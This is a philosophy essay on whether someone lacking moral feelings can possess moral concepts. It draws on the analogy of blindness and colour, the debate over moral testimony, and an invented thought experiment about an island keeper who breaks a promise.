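### Whether someone without the feeling could judge that it is merited

If wrong acts are those that merit disapproval, a person without moral feelings needs to be able to judge what merits disapproval. The example of fear suggests that she might. A woman who has never been afraid can still judge that a charging bull merits fear and a kitten doesn't, because she knows that bulls injure people and that fear makes people run away. She may even judge what merits fear better than someone who is terrified of spiders.

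But she succeeds because she can find out what is dangerous without being afraid. There may be no test for wrongness that is as independent of feeling. She might be told that the acts that merit indignation are those that harm people without good reason, but then she has to know which reasons are good enough. Most people settle this partly by noticing how they feel about particular cases. McDowell requires the ability to respond rationally to values, but he doesn't say in his reply whether someone could have that ability without the feelings.

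Sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgement depends on feeling, think that a person without moral feelings cannot possess moral concepts, or cannot possess them fully. Johnston argues in *The Authority of Affect* that someone who has never been moved by beauty, charm or horror does not know those values. On his view, a critic can still judge a painting coolly, provided that paintings have moved her before. His examples mostly concern how things strike the senses, and it is less obvious that "unfair" works like "charming". But they suggest that a person without moral feelings might know that an act was wrong, as one can know from reviews that a film is frightening, without knowing the particular way in which it was horrible.

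Jesse Prinz goes further in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He holds that the standard concept of wrong contains a sentiment, a lasting disposition to feel guilt at doing something and anger at others for doing it. One argument for this, summarised in the Japanese reading notes *Prinz(2007)『道徳の感情的構成』第一章「感情主義」* (2016), is that it explains why moral judgements affect what people do. People who feel guilty try to make up for what they did, and people who expect to feel guilty are more likely to resist temptation, so a judgement that includes the feeling would influence action.

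They could also go together for another reason. Smith mentions philosophers, including Philippa Foot and Peter Railton, who think that moral education gives most people moral beliefs and a separate desire to act on them. A person could then have the beliefs without the desire. Foot compares morality with etiquette, where someone may know that a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person, and not care.

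The colour experiments can't show which of these views is right, because Prinz's account of "wrong" closely resembles Peacocke's account of "red". Peacocke holds that a person fully possesses the concept of red only if she is disposed to apply it because of how things look to her. Someone who accepts this already denies that people born blind fully possess the concept, and can likewise deny that people without moral feelings fully possess the concept of wrong. Since Prinz is describing the standard concept of wrong, he can also allow that people without moral feelings have a non-standard one. The analogy is a problem only for a sentimentalist who grants that people born blind fully possess colour concepts but denies that people without moral feelings have any moral concepts.

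A related objection is that someone whose moral judgements never move her to act is only reporting what other people call wrong. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* traces this objection to R. M. Hare.

Ordinary opinion about such people gives little support to either side. Shaun Nichols imagined two men who feel no distress at hurting others. John is a psychopath. Bill is a mathematician who has concluded by reasoning alone that nobody should hurt anyone. According to the lecture handout *Egoism, scepticism, realism* (2022), Nichols claims that we think John understands moral principles and Bill does not. Since both men lack the feeling, its absence can't by itself explain why we judge them differently. Perhaps we assume that John learned the word "wrong" from other people in the usual way, while Bill has replaced it with an idea of his own. If so, we are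 judging them by something like deferential possession.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

It isn't odd for a blind woman to ask whether her coat is green and believe the answer, but many philosophers find a similar moral case odd. In Alison Hills's example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

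Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony". Sreenivasen (2023), who disagrees with the consensus, reports that philosophers widely agree that something is objectionable about accepting moral advice, even if it is sometimes permissible. The reaction also appears outside theory. Andow, in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed in a study that people think differently about testimony on moral and on descriptive matters.

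Sarah McGrath presents the difference as a puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts to discover, some people are presumably better at discovering them, and relying on them should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. The puzzle also arises for anyone who compares wrongness with redness, because we readily accept other people's word about colours even though colour concepts depend on human responses. Response-dependence therefore can't be what makes moral testimony suspect.

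Hills' explanation is that Eleanor gains knowledge without understanding. To understand why eating meat is wrong, she would have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases nobody has discussed with her. Like riding a bicycle, these abilities take practice, and a friend can't give them to her just by telling her something. Hills also thinks understanding affects the worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

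Others think the problem lies in Eleanor's character. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. Its user may do nothing wrong, but according to Hills' summary of Howell's view, relying on the app suggests that she lacks the feelings she would need to judge for herself, and its verdict may leave her unmoved and have little connection with her other beliefs. Hills replies that trusting a reliable person could be the first step towards acquiring what she lacks. That may be true of Eleanor, but someone who can't have moral feelings may never get further than trusting others.

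Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that nothing is wrong with moral testimony as such, and that the standard examples seem troubling for other reasons. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is shocking that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. In Eleanor's case, the question is so controversial that she has little reason to think her friend reliable about it. Everyday examples look quite different. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They suspect their own interests are affecting their judgement, so they ask a friend they trust.

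One of Sliwa's examples is especially close to the case of blindness. Anna wants to be polite but often can't tell whether an email sounds rude, so she relies on a friend who can. Sliwa says Anna has the concept of rudeness but applies it coarsely, so two emails that look the same to her may strike her friend as different. Sliwa compares learning to make such distinctions with learning to read X-rays, which takes a lot of practice. Anna can therefore hope to improve, whereas a person born blind cannot hope to get better at telling colours apart.

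*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that even if Hills is right about what Eleanor lacks, it follows only that relying on testimony is less than ideal, not that it is bad or that she would do better to ignore testimony. More importantly for the argument from colour, none of these writers doubts that Eleanor has the concept of wrong. Hills says that a person can understand the remark "that was unkind" without knowing why it is true. The dispute is about what a person needs besides the concept, such as a grasp of reasons or a good character. It therefore gives no reason to deny moral concepts to someone who takes all her moral verdicts on trust.

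Deference may even be more acceptable for someone without moral feelings than for Eleanor. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because we usually defer to a peer, who is no better placed to judge than we are. A person without moral feelings may not be her friends' peer on what is cruel, just as a blind woman is not her sighted friends' peer on the colour of a coat. Hills accepts that people whose judgement is poor enough may do better to find a good adviser and follow their advice.

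The real obstacle is practical, because people often disagree about moral questions. If the blind woman asks five people whether her coat is green, she will nearly always get the same answer from all of them. A man without moral feelings who asks five people whether eating meat is wrong may get three different answers, and he then has to choose whom to defer to. On easy questions, such as whether to save a drowning child, he can rely on others much as she does.

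### An invented wrong

People can't defer to others' verdict on a case that nobody has judged. When people born blind judged whether invented gems would match in colour, the researchers told them the colour, so they only had to work out how far it would hold across the gems. The equivalent test for moral concepts would be to judge an unfamiliar act and work out how far the verdict holds when the circumstances change.

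Suppose the people of an island sleep through the winter. Each sleeper has a keeper who has promised to turn a warm stone beside her bed every night. If he doesn't, she painlessly loses some of her memories and never notices they are gone. One keeper doesn't turn the stone for a week because he would rather go fishing.

The story avoids familiar words such as "steal" and "hurt", so participants would find it hard to answer by recalling what people say about similar sentences. The experimenter uses three versions. In the first, the island's council forbids keepers to leave a stone unturned. In the second, the council allows keepers to leave a stone unturned. In the third, the council still allows this, and the sleeper, while awake, had asked the keeper not to turn the stone because she wanted to forget an unhappy year. The table shows what four kinds of participant would say about the keeper.

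| | Goes only by rules | Goes only by pain | Goes only by loss | Weighs the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes fishing, council forbids it | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Goes fishing, council allows it | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sleeper asked him to, council allows it | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

Each shortcut gives a different pattern. Someone who understands that the keeper broke a promise and took something from the sleeper without her consent will see that the council's permission makes no difference to her loss, but her own request does. Seeing this comes close to what Hills means by drawing a similar conclusion from similar reasons.

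A participant could disagree with the last column and still pass. She might think that people should not give away their memories, even willingly. The experimenter should then ask her to explain, and use her explanation to predict her verdict on another case, such as a sleeper who asks her keeper to burn her old letters. If the participant judges by reasons, even unusual ones, her verdicts should be fairly predictable. Testing this matters more for moral concepts than for colour, because there is no agreed list of right moral answers to check hers against.

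Correct moral verdicts would not be conclusive either. Bromwich uses Tyler Burge's example of a man who calls the right things sofas but believes they are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. He applies the word correctly but misunderstands it. Similarly, a person might reliably pick out wrong acts but think "wrong" only means "likely to get you into trouble". Asking them what difference it would make if nobody ever found out could help expose this misunderstanding.

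Karen Jones' example of Peter, which Hills describes, shows how someone could fail the test. Peter is committed to opposing sexism, recognises obvious cases of it, and can sometimes see why a subtler case counts when the women he knows explain it. But he is bad at recognising new cases by himself. Jones concludes that he should take the women's word for it. Nothing in the example suggests that Peter lacks moral feeling, so feeling is evidently not enough for judging new cases well. The test could help to find out whether feeling is necessary, if people with very little of it took the test under conditions that gave them no reason to fake their answers.

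### How far reasons reach

The island test requires more of participants than the colour experiments did in one respect, because they have to reach a verdict themselves. But the story also gives them more of the information they need. An animal's way of life doesn't determine its colour, so a blind person who reasons perfectly may still think that polar bears are black. The facts about the keeper include everything relevant to whether he did wrong, so participants have to reason from them to a verdict but don't have to observe anything.

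Rationalists think that reason can discover what is wrong without feeling. Lenman's *Michael Smith and the Daleks* discusses Smith's version, on which the concept of a moral requirement is the concept of a requirement of reason that applies to people whatever they want. If that is right, someone without moral feelings who reasons well can discover for herself what is wrong, whereas a person born blind can't discover for herself that tomatoes are red. Her lack of moral feelings would no more limit her moral knowledge than deafness limits a mathematician's knowledge of mathematics.

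The difficulty is to explain how reason could criticise what a person wants for its own sake. A man who enjoys cruelty can know all the facts without contradicting himself. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects the answer he gave in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral truths are easier to reach than others. *ethics how hard can it be* (2025) argues that moral realists have to explain either how moral truths could be easier to reach if they don't depend on what we believe, or why so many people have mistakenly thought they are easier.

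Rationalism would support the conclusion that people can have moral concepts without moral feelings, but the comparison with colour would then be unnecessary. If wrongness is a matter of what reason requires, feelings do not define it, and the fourth premise is false. The colour findings matter most for the views in between, such as McDowell's, which hold that values depend on human responses but that reasons can still show a response to be inappropriate.

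On those views, much depends on whether wrong acts have anything in common that a person could recognise without feeling anything about them. The mixtures of light that look red have little in common apart from how they look, so a blind person can't extend "red" to a new mixture by studying the old ones. Lying, cruelty and breaking promises may have more in common, for instance that each treats someone in a way that person could reasonably object to. If so, someone without moral feelings could learn what these acts share and recognise it in the case of the keeper who went fishing. If only our feelings group them together, someone without those feelings could judge cases that closely resemble the ones they had heard about, but would make more mistakes as the cases became less familiar.
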